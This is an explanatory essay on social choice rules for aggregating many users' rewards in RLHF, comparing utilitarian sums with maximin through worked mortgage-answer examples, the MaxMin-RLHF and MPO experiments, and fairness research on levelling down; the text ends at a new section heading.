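# How maximin and utilitarian sums fail when combining many users' rewards

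## User rewards and two rules for combining them

Companies train chatbots partly on people's judgements of their answers. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, engineers fit a numerical score to those choices, and further training makes the language model more likely to give answers that score well. This works well when people want roughly the same thing. If they want different things, the developer needs a rule for combining their wishes into a single target, because one model has to serve them all.

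Economists and philosophers have long studied this problem as social choice theory, and two of their rules recur in work on language models. The utilitarian sum adds up everyone's scores and favours the model with the largest total. Maximin favours the model under which the worst-off person has the highest score. Both rules have serious arguments behind them, but in some cases each gives results that hardly anyone would accept. How often this happens depends a good deal on where the scores come from and what they mean.

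### From comparisons to a policy

Suppose a user, Ana, asks how a mortgage works, and the model can reply in two ways: briefly, or with every term explained. Ana sees the two replies side by side on many occasions and picks the brief one three times out of four. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into rewards by assuming that the probability of choosing answer $y$ over answer $y'$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

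$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

Equivalently, the difference in reward equals the natural logarithm of the odds. Ana's odds are 3 to 1, so the brief answer's reward is higher by ln 3, or about 1.10. Even odds would give a difference of zero, and odds of 99 to 1 would give a difference of about 4.60.

Real users almost never judge the same pair repeatedly. A reward model is therefore usually a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, and engineers fit it to many different comparisons at once. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the usual training target, which is to make the following sum as small as possible:

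$$\sum \log\left(1+e^{-(r(y^+)-r(y^-))}\right)$$

Here $y^+$ is the answer the person chose and $y^-$ the one they rejected. Each term shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected one's, and is large when the network confidently predicts the wrong choice. The fitted network can then score answers that nobody has compared.

The next stage trains the policy, the system's rule for responding, which gives each possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. Training starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it stood before any preference training, and looks for the policy that maximises

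$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is the KL penalty, which uses the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new policy's answers. This average grows as the new probabilities move away from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explains that engineers include the penalty because, without it, the policy exploits errors in the reward model and gets high scores for degenerate answers.

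For a fixed reward, the best policy gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If the reference policy gives Ana's two answers equal chances, and we count the brief answer's reward as 1.10 and the explained answer's as zero, the trained policy gives the brief one 75% at $\beta = 1$, since $e^{1.10}$ is about 3. At $\beta = 0.5$ the odds become 9 to 1. At $\beta = 1$, giving the brief answer every time would raise the average reward from 0.82 to 1.10, but it would also raise the penalty from 0.13 to 0.69, so the reward minus the penalty would fall from 0.69 to 0.41.

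### One reward model per user, and two ways to combine them

Developers commonly pool everyone's comparisons and fit a single reward model. Pooling destroys information that both rules need. Suppose Ana and another user, Ben, each pick the brief answer 75% of the time, giving each a reward gap of 1.10. If instead Ana picks it 99% of the time and Ben 51%, their gaps are 4.60 and 0.04, which average 2.32, more than twice as much. In both cases, the brief answer wins 75% of the pooled comparisons, so a single reward model fitted to them has a gap of 1.10.

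Halpern and colleagues state the general version, that unless choice probabilities rise linearly with reward differences, two populations can produce identical pooled comparisons and still differ in average reward. Their survey also covers work showing that one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population in which everyone is indifferent from one split evenly between two groups with strong opposing preferences. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough. The information is therefore not hard to collect in principle, but whoever collects it has to record which person made each comparison.

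Both rules therefore start from a separate reward model $r_i$ for each user $i$. Write $u_i(\pi)$ for the average reward that user $i$ gets from policy $\pi$, over prompts and over the policy's answers. A welfare function turns the list $u_1(\pi), \dots, u_n(\pi)$ into one ranking of policies. The utilitarian sum and maximin are

$$W_{\text{sum}}(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(\pi) \qquad\text{and}\qquad W_{\text{min}}(\pi) = \min_i u_i(\pi)$$

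When the number of users is fixed, adding and averaging their rewards give the same ranking. Either function can replace the single reward in the training objective, with the KL penalty unchanged.

Adding a third user and comparing three policies shows how the two rules can disagree. The new user, Cleo, is buying a first home and does not know the vocabulary. *Brief* suits people who know the terms. *Explained* defines them. *Padded* gives the same definitions with added filler, which irritates Ana and Ben but makes no difference to Cleo. The rewards are invented, and we assume for now that a reward of 4 means the same thing for every user.

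| Policy | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 9 | 8 | 1 | 18 | 1 |
| Explained | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 | 4 |
| Padded | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 |

Brief has the highest sum. Maximin rejects Brief because Cleo's reward is 1, and the other two policies tie for first. Mixing does not reconcile the rules here. If the policy gives the brief answer with probability $p$ and the explained one otherwise, the total is $14 + 4p$ and Cleo's reward is $4 - 3p$, so $p = 1$ is best under the sum and $p = 0$ is best under maximin.

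The sum is also easier to use in training, because a developer can first average the users' reward models and then train on the average as if it came from one person. This shortcut does not work for maximin, because which user is worst off depends on the policy and can change during training.

Few developers have enough data to fit a reward model for every individual, so in practice the "users" are often groups. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), which applies maximin to groups, defines a group's preference between two answers as the share of its members who prefer the first. Whoever draws the groups therefore also decides who can count as worst off. For example, Ana and Cleo could form one group and Ben another. If we average rewards within each group, instead of choices, to keep the arithmetic easy, the groups get 5 and 8 under Brief and 4.5 and 5 under Explained. Maximin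 over these groups picks Brief, which it rejected when Cleo was counted separately, even though Cleo still gets 1. Averaging within a group works like a utilitarian sum, so Ana's high reward offsets Cleo's low one before the developer applies any rule between groups.

### What speaks for each rule

The strongest formal support for adding up comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who proved an aggregation theorem in 1955. It has three premises:

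- Each individual's preferences over risky prospects obey the axioms of expected utility, so that a number $u_i$ represents them and the value of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes.
- The social ranking obeys the same axioms, with its own number $u$.
- If every individual is indifferent between two prospects, so is society. This is Pareto indifference.

It follows that $u = \sum_i a_i u_i + b$ for some constants $a_i$ and $b$. In outline, Pareto indifference means that social utility can depend only on the list of individual utilities. For both social and individual utility, the utility of a 50–50 gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities. The function from individual utilities to social utility must therefore preserve midpoints, and only a weighted sum plus a constant does that.

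Work on language models relies heavily on this result. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites it to justify considering only weighted sums, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, cite it to justify targeting the population's average utility. The theorem does not fully justify the average, because it leaves the weights $a_i$ open. Equal weights also require that the rule ignore names (anonymity) and some reason to think that one unit of Ana's utility matches one unit of Cleo's. Amartya Sen, the economist and philosopher, also questioned whether numbers that only summarise people's choices between gambles measure how well off they are.

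Maximin violates the second premise, which is easy to see with a language model because it chooses its answers at random. Suppose one policy gives Ana a reward of 1 and Ben 0, and another does the reverse. Maximin scores both at 0. A policy that tosses a coin between them gives each user 0.5 on average, so maximin ranks the mixture above both original policies, which an expected-utility ranking can never do. It is less clear whether this counts against maximin, since many people think tossing a coin for a benefit is fairer than handing it to Ana, and they would reject the premise before accepting that the coin toss is no better.

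John Rawls made the best-known case against adding up in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). One person may reasonably accept pain today for a larger benefit next year, because the same person gets both. A sum applies this reasoning to a whole population, even though the losses and gains fall on different people, and Ana's 9 does nothing for Cleo. Sen made the related objection that a sum does not depend on how rewards are distributed, so 6, 6 and 6 counts the same as 9, 8 and 1. If one person's gain does not compensate for another's loss, it seems natural to judge a policy from the position of the person with the strongest complaint.

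This argument gives a reason to distrust totals, but it isn't enough to show that the smallest gain to the worst-off person outweighs any loss to the rest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Rawls compared people's shares of primary goods (such as rights, opportunities and income), not their welfare, and endorsed leximin, the version of maximin that breaks ties by looking at the second worst-off person, then the third, and so on.

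The tie between Explained and Padded is a reason to want that version. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) distinguishes two principles named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Weak Pareto requires a rule to rank one option above another if *everyone* is better off under it. Strong Pareto requires the same if at least one person is better off and nobody is worse off. Maximin satisfies the weak principle, because the lowest reward rises if everyone gains. It violates the strong one, because it ranks Explained and Padded equally even though Explained is better for Ana and Ben and no worse for Cleo. The sum satisfies both principles. So does leximin, which breaks the tie at Cleo's 4 by comparing the next-lowest rewards, 5 under Explained and 4 under Padded.

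With that repair, the two rules are a less arbitrary pair than they look. Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers proved in 1978 that if rewards share one zero and one unit and carry no further information, every rule for three or more people that meets a fairly mild list of demands either is leximin or ranks by the sum, with some freedom about ties. The rule must rank every list of rewards, satisfy strong Pareto, and not depend on who gets which reward or on people whose rewards do not change. In at least one conflict between a better-off and a worse-off person, it must also not favor the better-off one.

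### What each rule has to compare

This all assumes that a 4 in one column means the same as a 4 in another. The two rules rely on that assumption in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes *level* comparisons (is Cleo under Brief worse off than Ana under Explained?) from *unit* comparisons (does Cleo gain more from a switch than Ana loses?).

The sum needs units only. Replace each $u_i$ by $a u_i + b_i$, with the same positive $a$ for everyone and a separate constant $b_i$ for each user:

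$$\sum_i (a u_i + b_i) = a \sum_i u_i + \sum_i b_i$$

The last term is the same for every policy, so it does not affect the ranking. Different multipliers $a_i$ would change the weights and could change the ranking.

Maximin only needs reward levels to be comparable across users. Applying the same increasing function $\varphi$ to every user's rewards leaves the maximin ranking unchanged, because $\min_i \varphi(u_i) = \varphi(\min_i u_i)$. But adding a different constant to each user's rewards can change which user is worst off.

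Three changes to the earlier numbers show the difference, for the choice between Brief and Explained.

| Change to the rewards | Sum picks | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|
| None | Brief (18 to 14) | Explained (4 to 1) |
| Add 5 to all of Cleo's | Brief (23 to 19) | Brief (6 to 5) |
| Multiply all of Cleo's by 3 | Explained (22 to 20) | Explained (5 to 3) |
| Take logarithms of everyone's | Explained (4.61 to 4.28) | Explained (1.39 to 0) |

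Moving Cleo's zero reverses maximin's choice but not the sum's. Changing Cleo's unit reverses the sum's choice. Maximin's choice stays the same in the third row partly by luck, because changing one user's unit also changes that user's reward levels. Multiplying Cleo's rewards by 10 instead of 3 makes Ben's 8 the lowest reward under Brief, while the lowest under Explained is 5, so maximin switches to Brief.

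### What comparisons leave open

Comparison data do not determine the zero point of a user's reward. The Bradley–Terry formula contains only the difference $r(y) - r(y')$, so a constant added to both rewards cancels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, makes this point for a single constant, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves it for any function $c(x)$ of the prompt. The zero point can therefore be chosen separately for each user and prompt.

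Rawat gives an example in which a machine's owner either keeps or replaces its engine. At low mileage, the true rewards are 1.00 for keeping and −0.50 for replacing. Rawat computes the best policy for these rewards and then works backwards from the policy to the rewards, as some training methods implicitly do. The recovered values are 0.24 and −1.26. Keeping is still worth 1.50 more than replacing, and every predicted choice is the same, but both values are 0.76 lower. At high mileage, the same procedure raises both values by 0.10. These shifts do not affect which policy is best for a single user. When many users' rewards are combined, the shifts do not change which option has the highest sum, as the algebra shows, but they can change which option maximin selects.

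The unit is a subtler matter. A more general version of the formula gives each user a number $\eta_i$ for how consistently that user chooses the answer with the higher reward:

$$P_i(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta_i (r_i(y)-r_i(y'))}}$$

The larger $\eta_i$ is, the more consistent the user's choices are. Ana's 75% fits a reward gap of 1.10 with $\eta = 1$, but it also fits a gap of 11 with $\eta = 0.1$, which would describe someone who cares ten times as much and chooses carelessly. We can estimate only the product of $\eta_i$ and the reward gap from the data. Standard practice sets $\eta_i = 1$ for everybody, which makes the common unit of reward the amount that changes a person's odds by a factor of $e$.

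There are good reasons to doubt the assumption. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparison probabilities alone cannot separate a person's rewards from their attention and default habits, so a distracted user looks the same as one with weak preferences. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues that choice frequencies can badly misstate how much an improvement matters. If everyone prefers a version without a typo and everyone prefers a version without a dangerous error, the two frequencies are equal. The paper also finds that Bradley–Terry poorly predicts the ratings people give when asked directly how much better an answer is. The model can exaggerate rewards too, because it assigns enormous reward gaps to a user who never wavers. That user may resemble a utility monster, someone whose gains are so large that maximizing the sum favors them at everyone else's expense.

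Together, the two gaps mean that we can replace $r_i$ by $a_i r_i + c_i(x)$ and $\eta_i$ by $\eta_i / a_i$, with a different $a_i$ and $c_i$ for each user, without changing any choice probability. A rule that used only information from the comparisons would have to give the same ranking after every such replacement. Blackorby and Bossert set out the classical result that no rule can do this while also ignoring users' names and satisfying weak Pareto.

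An example with two users shows why. Anonymity makes the reward lists (1, 2) and (2, 1) equally good. Rescaling each user's rewards separately can turn these lists into (1, 5) and (3, 4), or into (1, 5) and (2, 3), so the two lists in each new pair must also be equally good. Then (3, 4) and (2, 3) are equally good too, even though both users are better off under (3, 4).

So any system that applies either rule adds information that the comparisons did not contain. Aouad and colleagues add it openly, through an "outside option" worth exactly 0 to every user, which sets the zero, and random noise with the same distribution for every user, which sets the unit. Other sources of information may help. Halpern and colleagues mention the time a person takes to choose, which gives some indication of how strongly they feel. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) defines utilities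 as comparable when they share a unit of measurement, as prices in one currency do. For a chatbot, the unit might be minutes that a user would wait for a better answer. The paper's construction determines each utility up to an additive constant, which is all the sum requires, but maximin would still need someone to specify each user's zero.

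## MaxMin-RLHF and whether maximin levels users down

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues presented in 2024, was an early attempt to train a language model by maximin. It is now mostly of historical interest, because its models were small and researchers have since found more efficient ways to pursue the same goal. But its results are still useful for studying what better-off users lose under maximin. Critics of equality have long worried about levelling down, which means making better-off people worse off without helping anyone. Maximin is an obvious candidate for this problem because it depends only on how well the worst-off user does.

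### Finding the groups and serving the worst-off one

Chakraborty and colleagues start with a proof that a pooled reward model must misrepresent a distinctive minority. They assume that a reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, so that a reward model is just a list of weights $\phi$. Let $\phi^*$ be the weights that best fit everyone's comparisons together, and $\phi_u^*$ the weights that best fit group $u$ alone. Then

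$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \ge \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D}$$

Here $\eta(u)$ is the group's share of the population, $D$ is an upper limit on the length of the feature vector, and $\epsilon$ measures how unusual the group's preferences are. With two groups and one pair of answers, $\epsilon$ is the difference between their choice probabilities. If 90% of one group and 20% of the other prefer the brief answer, $\epsilon$ is 0.7. The bound rises as the group's share falls, and more data does not lower it, because it holds even for the best possible fit.

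Their remedy is to fit one reward model per group. Since nobody tells the system which group a user belongs to, it has to work this out from the comparisons. It uses expectation-maximisation, a method that alternates between guessing the groups and fitting a model to each guess:

1. The developer fixes the number of groups and starts with one rough reward model for each.
2. For each user, the system takes the probability that a reward model gives to each choice the user made, and multiplies these probabilities together. The user joins the group whose model gives the highest product.
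3. The system refits each reward model to the comparisons of its current members.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.

Suppose Ana has made three choices. One reward model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and the other gives 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. The products are 0.504 and 0.072, so Ana joins the first model's group. A user whose tastes fit neither model still has to join one of the two groups.

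Policy training then follows a simple loop. The system estimates each group's average reward under the current policy and picks the group with the lowest. It updates the policy to raise that group's reward alone, with the usual KL penalty, and then checks again which group is lowest. The update uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the policy a little at a time. If two groups stand at 3 and 5, for example, the next update serves the group at 3. Once the rewards have moved to, say, 4.5 and 4.2, it is the other group's turn. (Being lowest brings attention, which gives users a reason to misreport their preferences.)

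### What the experiments found

The smaller experiment used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to write film reviews. Chakraborty and colleagues built preference data in which 80% of the users wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. A policy trained on one pooled reward model wrote positive reviews but did not keep them short. The MaxMin-RLHF policy wrote reviews that were both positive and short. A review can easily be both, so the experiment does not test what happens when one group's gain is the other's loss.

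The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and had GPT-4 play the users. There were three pairs of groups, with instructions that pull in opposite directions:

- One group wanted answers that a primary-school pupil could follow, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand.
- One group wanted concise answers, and the other wanted very informative ones with all the background.
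- One group wanted a friendly, funny tone, and the other wanted an unfriendly one.

With 30 simulated users in each group, the clustering step sorted everyone correctly by the fourth round. This was probably an easy test, because every member of a group followed the same one-sentence instruction.

Chakraborty and colleagues also fitted a pooled reward model to different mixes of the school and PhD groups. With equal numbers, the model correctly predicted 70.4% of the choices made by the group that was the minority in the other mixes. This fell to 48.8% when the majority was twice as large, 45.2% at six to one and 42% at ten to one. Accuracy for the majority rose from 66.8% to between 71.6% and 72.8%. At ten to one, the pooled model does worse than chance for the minority. This makes sense if the groups want opposite things, because a model that has learned the majority's preferences will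 tend to pick the answer that the minority rejects.

The next table shows the trained policies' win rates against the original Tulu2-7B, in percent, as judged by GPT-4. Each cell lists the majority's win rate first, then the minority's.

| Training | School / PhD | Concise / informative | Friendly / unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.50 / 60.00 | 54.50 / 56.00 | 57.78 / 55.56 |
| Pooled, 1:1 | 56.00 / 51.97 | 53.73 / 54.00 | 55.85 / 52.62 |
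| Pooled, 2:1 | 57.78 / 44.00 | 55.55 / 51.72 | 55.56 / 48.89 |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 54.81 / 48.00 | 52.14 / 49.40 | 58.06 / 46.67 |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 55.11 / 45.08 | 53.96 / 45.98 | 56.00 / 45.00 |

Taken at face value, maximin barely hurt the majority. The minority did better under MaxMin-RLHF than under any of the pooled models and, more surprisingly, so did the majority in nine of the twelve comparisons. In the other three, the majority lost 0.28 points on reading level, 1.05 on length and 0.28 on tone, while the minority gained 16.00, 4.28 and 8.89 points over the same pooled models.

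However, the figures are too noisy to support that conclusion. The test used only 50 prompts, and a win rate near 55% on 50 independent comparisons has a standard error of about 7 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real loss of 5 points. Strangely, one policy also beat the original model both for people who want friendliness and for people who want the opposite. GPT-4 may have been crediting general improvements in quality, whichever instruction it was following. If so, the preferences were more compatible in practice than their wording suggests, and the majority had little to lose.

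The experiments also don't compare MaxMin-RLHF with the utilitarian sum. Unlike the pooled method, MaxMin-RLHF keeps a separate reward model for each group and optimizes for whichever group is worst off. Training a policy on the average of the two reward models would have shown how much of the minority's gain came from each change, but Chakraborty and colleagues did not do this.

### Cost and stability

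Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) came closer to making that comparison in *MPO*. They trained Qwen 2.5-7B to be helpful, harmless and humorous, treating the three objectives much like three groups of users. They compared MaxMin-RLHF with Reward Soups, which trains one model per objective and combines the models with equal weights.

Their own method, MPO, also looks for the maximin policy but takes a shortcut. If $\pi_k$ is the policy trained for objective $k$ alone, and the rewards are on a suitable common scale, then the maximin policy has the form

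$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \prod_k \pi_k(y \mid x)^{\lambda_k}$$

where the weights $\lambda_k$ are at least zero and add up to one. Once a developer has the separate policies, only the weights remain to be found, and that takes no further reinforcement learning.

The table shows each policy's win rate against the reference model, in percent and ignoring ties, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges.

| Policy | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Lowest |
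|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soups, $\beta = 0.1$ | 44.8 | 59.4 | 56.4 | 44.8 |
| MaxMin-RLHF, $\beta = 0.1$ | 44.6 | 56.1 | 51.4 | 44.6 |
| MPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 46.3 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 46.3 |
| Reward Soups, $\beta = 0.5$ | 51.9 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| MaxMin-RLHF, $\beta = 0.5$ | 46.1 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 46.1 |
| MPO, $\beta = 0.5$ | 54.9 | 53.1 | 57.1 | 53.1 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, equal weights beat MaxMin-RLHF on all three objectives. At $\beta = 0.5$, MaxMin-RLHF did better on humour, but its lowest score was 3.9 points below that of Reward Soups.

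I don't think the maximin rule causes this, because by definition no available policy has a higher lowest score than the true maximin policy.

The reference model would score 50 on everything if compared with itself, so a policy whose lowest score is 44.6 is not the maximin policy by the judges' scores. Either the reward models disagreed with the judges or training did not reach its target. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the MaxMin-RLHF policy learned from off-the-shelf reward models while the single-objective policies learned directly from preference data.

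Wang and colleagues describe MaxMin-RLHF as unstable, because the objectives conflict during training, and as computationally demanding, because it needs several reward models and repeated reinforcement learning. The computation required limited their own tests to two values of $\beta$. They also had to rescale the rewards first, since a reward that is lower than the others for every answer would alone determine the objective.

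### Equality, maximin and leximin

Chakraborty and colleagues call the principle behind their objective egalitarian, but that label covers rules that disagree about very simple cases. Each cell in the table shows which pair of rewards a rule picks. Strict equality ranks outcomes only by the gap between the two users' rewards.

| Choice | Strict equality | Maximin | Leximin | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
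| (4, 4) or (5, 9) | (4, 4) | (5, 9) | (5, 9) | (5, 9) |
| (5, 5) or (5, 9) | (5, 5) | Tie | (5, 9) | (5, 9) |
| (5.1, 5.1) or (5, 9) | (5.1, 5.1) | (5.1, 5.1) | (5.1, 5.1) | (5, 9) |

Strict equality is the only one of these rules that favours levelling down. It picks (5, 5) over (5, 9), although one user loses 4 and the other gains nothing. It even picks (4, 4) over (5, 9), which leaves both users worse off. Maximin never requires levelling down, but permits it when the lowest reward stays the same. Leximin satisfies strong Pareto, so it never permits levelling down.

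Choosing (5.1, 5.1) over (5, 9) benefits one user, although people sometimes call it levelling down too. Under maximin and leximin, one user loses 3.9 so that the other can gain 0.1, a loss of 39 units for every unit gained. That trade-off may well be absurd. If it is, the problem is how much weight these rules give the worst-off user, and a better tie-breaking rule will not fix it.

Leximin's tie-break can cause losses just as large. *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation* (Gibson, 2021) discusses the choice between (6, 6, 2) and (55, 5, 2). Maximin ranks them equally. Leximin picks (6, 6, 2) because the second worst-off person gets 6 instead of 5, even though the best-off person gets 49 less. A developer could instead break maximin's ties by the sum, which would pick (55, 5, 2) and rule out levelling down as well as leximin does.

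The implications of Rawls's own principle are less clear. Gibson reports that the philosopher G. A. Cohen distinguished two versions of it. If inequalities are acceptable only when they make the worst-off better off, then (5, 10) is no improvement on (5, 8), because the person at 5 gains nothing from the extra inequality. If inequalities only have to be compatible with the worst-off doing as well as possible, (5, 10) is acceptable. Gibson thinks Rawls did not have to choose between the two, because his principle concerns whether a society's basic institutions are justifiable to everyone and was not meant to rank individual allocations. On that reading, a developer who applies maximin to reward scores needs some other argument for doing so.

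### Parfit's objection and the egalitarian reply

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the levelling-down objection its best-known form. If inequality is bad in itself, then taking away the better-off's advantage must make the outcome better in at least one respect, even if nobody gains. The critics of equality whom Parfit describes find this very hard to believe. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, give the example of making access to public housing equal by abolishing public housing. The objection gets its force from the person-affecting view that an outcome cannot be better unless it is better for someone.

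Most egalitarians reply that equality is one value among several. On this view, abolishing public housing would be better in one respect but much worse overall, so they can oppose it as firmly as anyone. This reply gives them a reason to oppose the abolition, but it won't persuade someone who sees nothing good about it. The philosopher Larry Temkin goes further and rejects the person-affecting view. He argues that many people would think it unjust if sinners fared better than saints in the afterlife, even if correcting this would make nobody better off.

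Another reply is that levelling down sometimes has good indirect effects. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe how Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the validity of the state's marriage law was in dispute. Gay and lesbian residents saw this as support for their claim to marry. Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools when it had to desegregate them, and the US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. Both decisions took a benefit away from everyone, but they differed in what they expressed and in their likely consequences, which a list of users' current rewards does not include.

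Defenders of maximin don't need any of these replies, because maximin gives no value to equality itself. It is closer to what Parfit called the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and it takes that idea to its limit. Maximin does have difficulty with ties, where two options leave the worst-off person equally well off.

### Why the better-off users' surplus is unprotected

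When two outcomes tie under maximin, training still has to settle on one policy, and the better-off users' rewards have no influence on which. In the mortgage example, the brief answer is worth 9 to Ana, 8 to Ben and 1 to Cleo. The explained answer is worth 5, 5 and 4 to them, and the padded answer is worth 4 to each. Maximin ranks the explained and padded answers equally because the lowest reward is 4 in both cases, even though Ana and Ben prefer the explained one.

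If the reference policy gives the three answers probabilities of 50%, 10% and 40%, average rewards are 6.6 for Ana, 6.1 for Ben and 2.5 for Cleo. Cleo's reward is never above 4 and the others' rewards are never below 4, so every update aims to raise Cleo's reward. With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the three reference probabilities by $e^1$, $e^4$ and $e^4$ and rescales them, giving about 5%, 19% and 76%.

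Cleo now gets 3.86, Ana 4.43 and Ben 4.38. Moving the padded answer's 76% probability to the explained answer would leave Cleo's reward unchanged and give Ana and Ben 0.76 more each. Training does not make this move because it would increase the KL penalty without raising Cleo's reward. The padded answer remains four times as likely as the explained one only because it was four times as likely before training.

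There is a general reason for this. Wang and colleagues use a standard minimax theorem to rewrite the maximin objective as a weighted sum:

$$\max_\pi \min_k u_k(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = \min_\lambda \max_\pi \sum_k \lambda_k u_k(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

The weights $\lambda_k$ add up to one, and the minimisation sets them to make the total as low as possible, so any group whose reward is above the minimum gets a weight of zero. In the mortgage example, Cleo has all the weight. In the experiment with three objectives, the weight on humour was close to zero at $\beta = 0.1$, but training for harmlessness happened to raise the humour reward as well. If the two objectives had conflicted, the method would not have protected the humour reward until it became the lowest.

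Leximin is of limited help here because learned scores almost never tie exactly. If Cleo's reward model mistakenly scores the padded answer 4.01 instead of 4, leximin ranks Padded above Explained, even though Ana and Ben each lose a full point.

### Evidence from fair machine learning

Most of the practical evidence on levelling down comes from classifiers, which sort people or images into categories. Researchers often try to make a classifier fair by equalising some measure of its performance across groups. One common criterion, equal opportunity, requires the same true positive rate in every group, meaning that the classifier detects the same share of the actual positive cases in each.

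Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, tested existing fairness methods on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They compared accuracy on photographs labelled male and not male, averaged over 13 attributes that a classifier had to recognise. Every method reduced accuracy for both groups, and the gap narrowed because the better-off group lost more.

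Their explanation starts by splitting each group's error into label noise $N$, bias $B$ (the failure to fit even the training data) and variance $V$ (the additional error on new data). The gap between groups $A$ and $B$ is then

$$|N_A + B_A + V_A - (N_B + B_B + V_B)|$$

Large vision networks fit their training images almost perfectly, so the bias nearly vanishes. The noise terms drop out because each image has only one label. This leaves $|V_A - V_B|$, a difference in errors on new images, which can't be measured on the training images. A fairness constraint on the training data already holds, so it has no errors to move from one group to another. But a method can still narrow the gap on new images by making the classifier worse. In the extreme case, a classifier that always predicts "yes" satisfies equal opportunity.

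Zietlow and colleagues improved accuracy by generating more varied training images. In a test with 10,000 original images, accuracy for the worse-off group rose from 85.68% to 85.93%, and overall accuracy rose from 89.41% to 89.57%. But the equal-opportunity gap widened from 23.18 to 25.00 points, so a developer who judged the method only by the gap would have rejected it. Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging classifiers by the accuracy of the worst-off group, which is maximin with accuracy as the reward.

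It is hard to say how common levelling down is, because researchers usually report only the size of the gap between groups, not who gained or lost. Mittelstadt and colleagues give no overall frequency, but they ran introductory examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both, the software reached parity partly by raising the disadvantaged group's results and partly by lowering the advantaged group's. They argue that developers can avoid such losses by using tools that improve results for disadvantaged groups without making others worse off.

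Their cancer screening example shows how the avoidable harm arises. Suppose a system misses more cancers among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can reclassify some Black patients with uncertain results as high risk, which catches more cancers but also causes some false alarms. If a gap remains, they can close it by reclassifying some white patients as low risk, but the system then misses more cancers among white patients and no Black patient benefits. A developer who wants equal detection rates has a reason to make both changes, while maximin supports only the first, because it helps Black patients. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum acceptable rates for every group.

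Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, prove that minimising the largest group error, which is maximin applied to errors, is never worse for any group than equalising errors. Let $g'$ be the error rate shared by all groups under an equal-error model, and let $g_i$ be group $i$'s error rate under the minimax model. The minimax model has the smallest possible maximum group error, so $g_i \le g'$ for every group. If $g_i < g'$ for some group, the equal-error model has reached equality by giving that group more errors than it needed to have.

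This happened in real data. In predictions of bicycle rentals in Seoul, with the four seasons as groups, equalising errors raised the errors for autumn and winter without lowering them for spring or summer. The result was worse on COMPAS, a set of arrest records from Florida that researchers use to predict reoffending. With groups defined by race and sex, the minimax model's largest group error was about 0.325, and some groups had errors as low as 0.295. Equalising errors put every group between 0.38 and 0.39, so every group, including the worst-off, had a lower error under minimax.

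Diana and colleagues also address ties, since several models can have the same largest group error but different overall error. They minimise overall error while keeping every group's error within a chosen limit. If the limit equals the minimax value, the better-off groups' errors break ties between models that are equally good for the worst-off group. MaxMin-RLHF has no step for breaking such ties.

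This still leaves open how much a gain for the worst-off group is worth. With about 160,000 training images and four groups defined by gender and whether the attribute was present, Zietlow and colleagues' method raised the lowest group accuracy from 61.74% to 68.06%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.37% to 85.77%. Many people would accept losing 1.6 points overall to gain 6.3 points in the worst-off group, but maximin would justify the same loss even if that group gained only a hundredth of a point.

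## The user who cannot be satisfied

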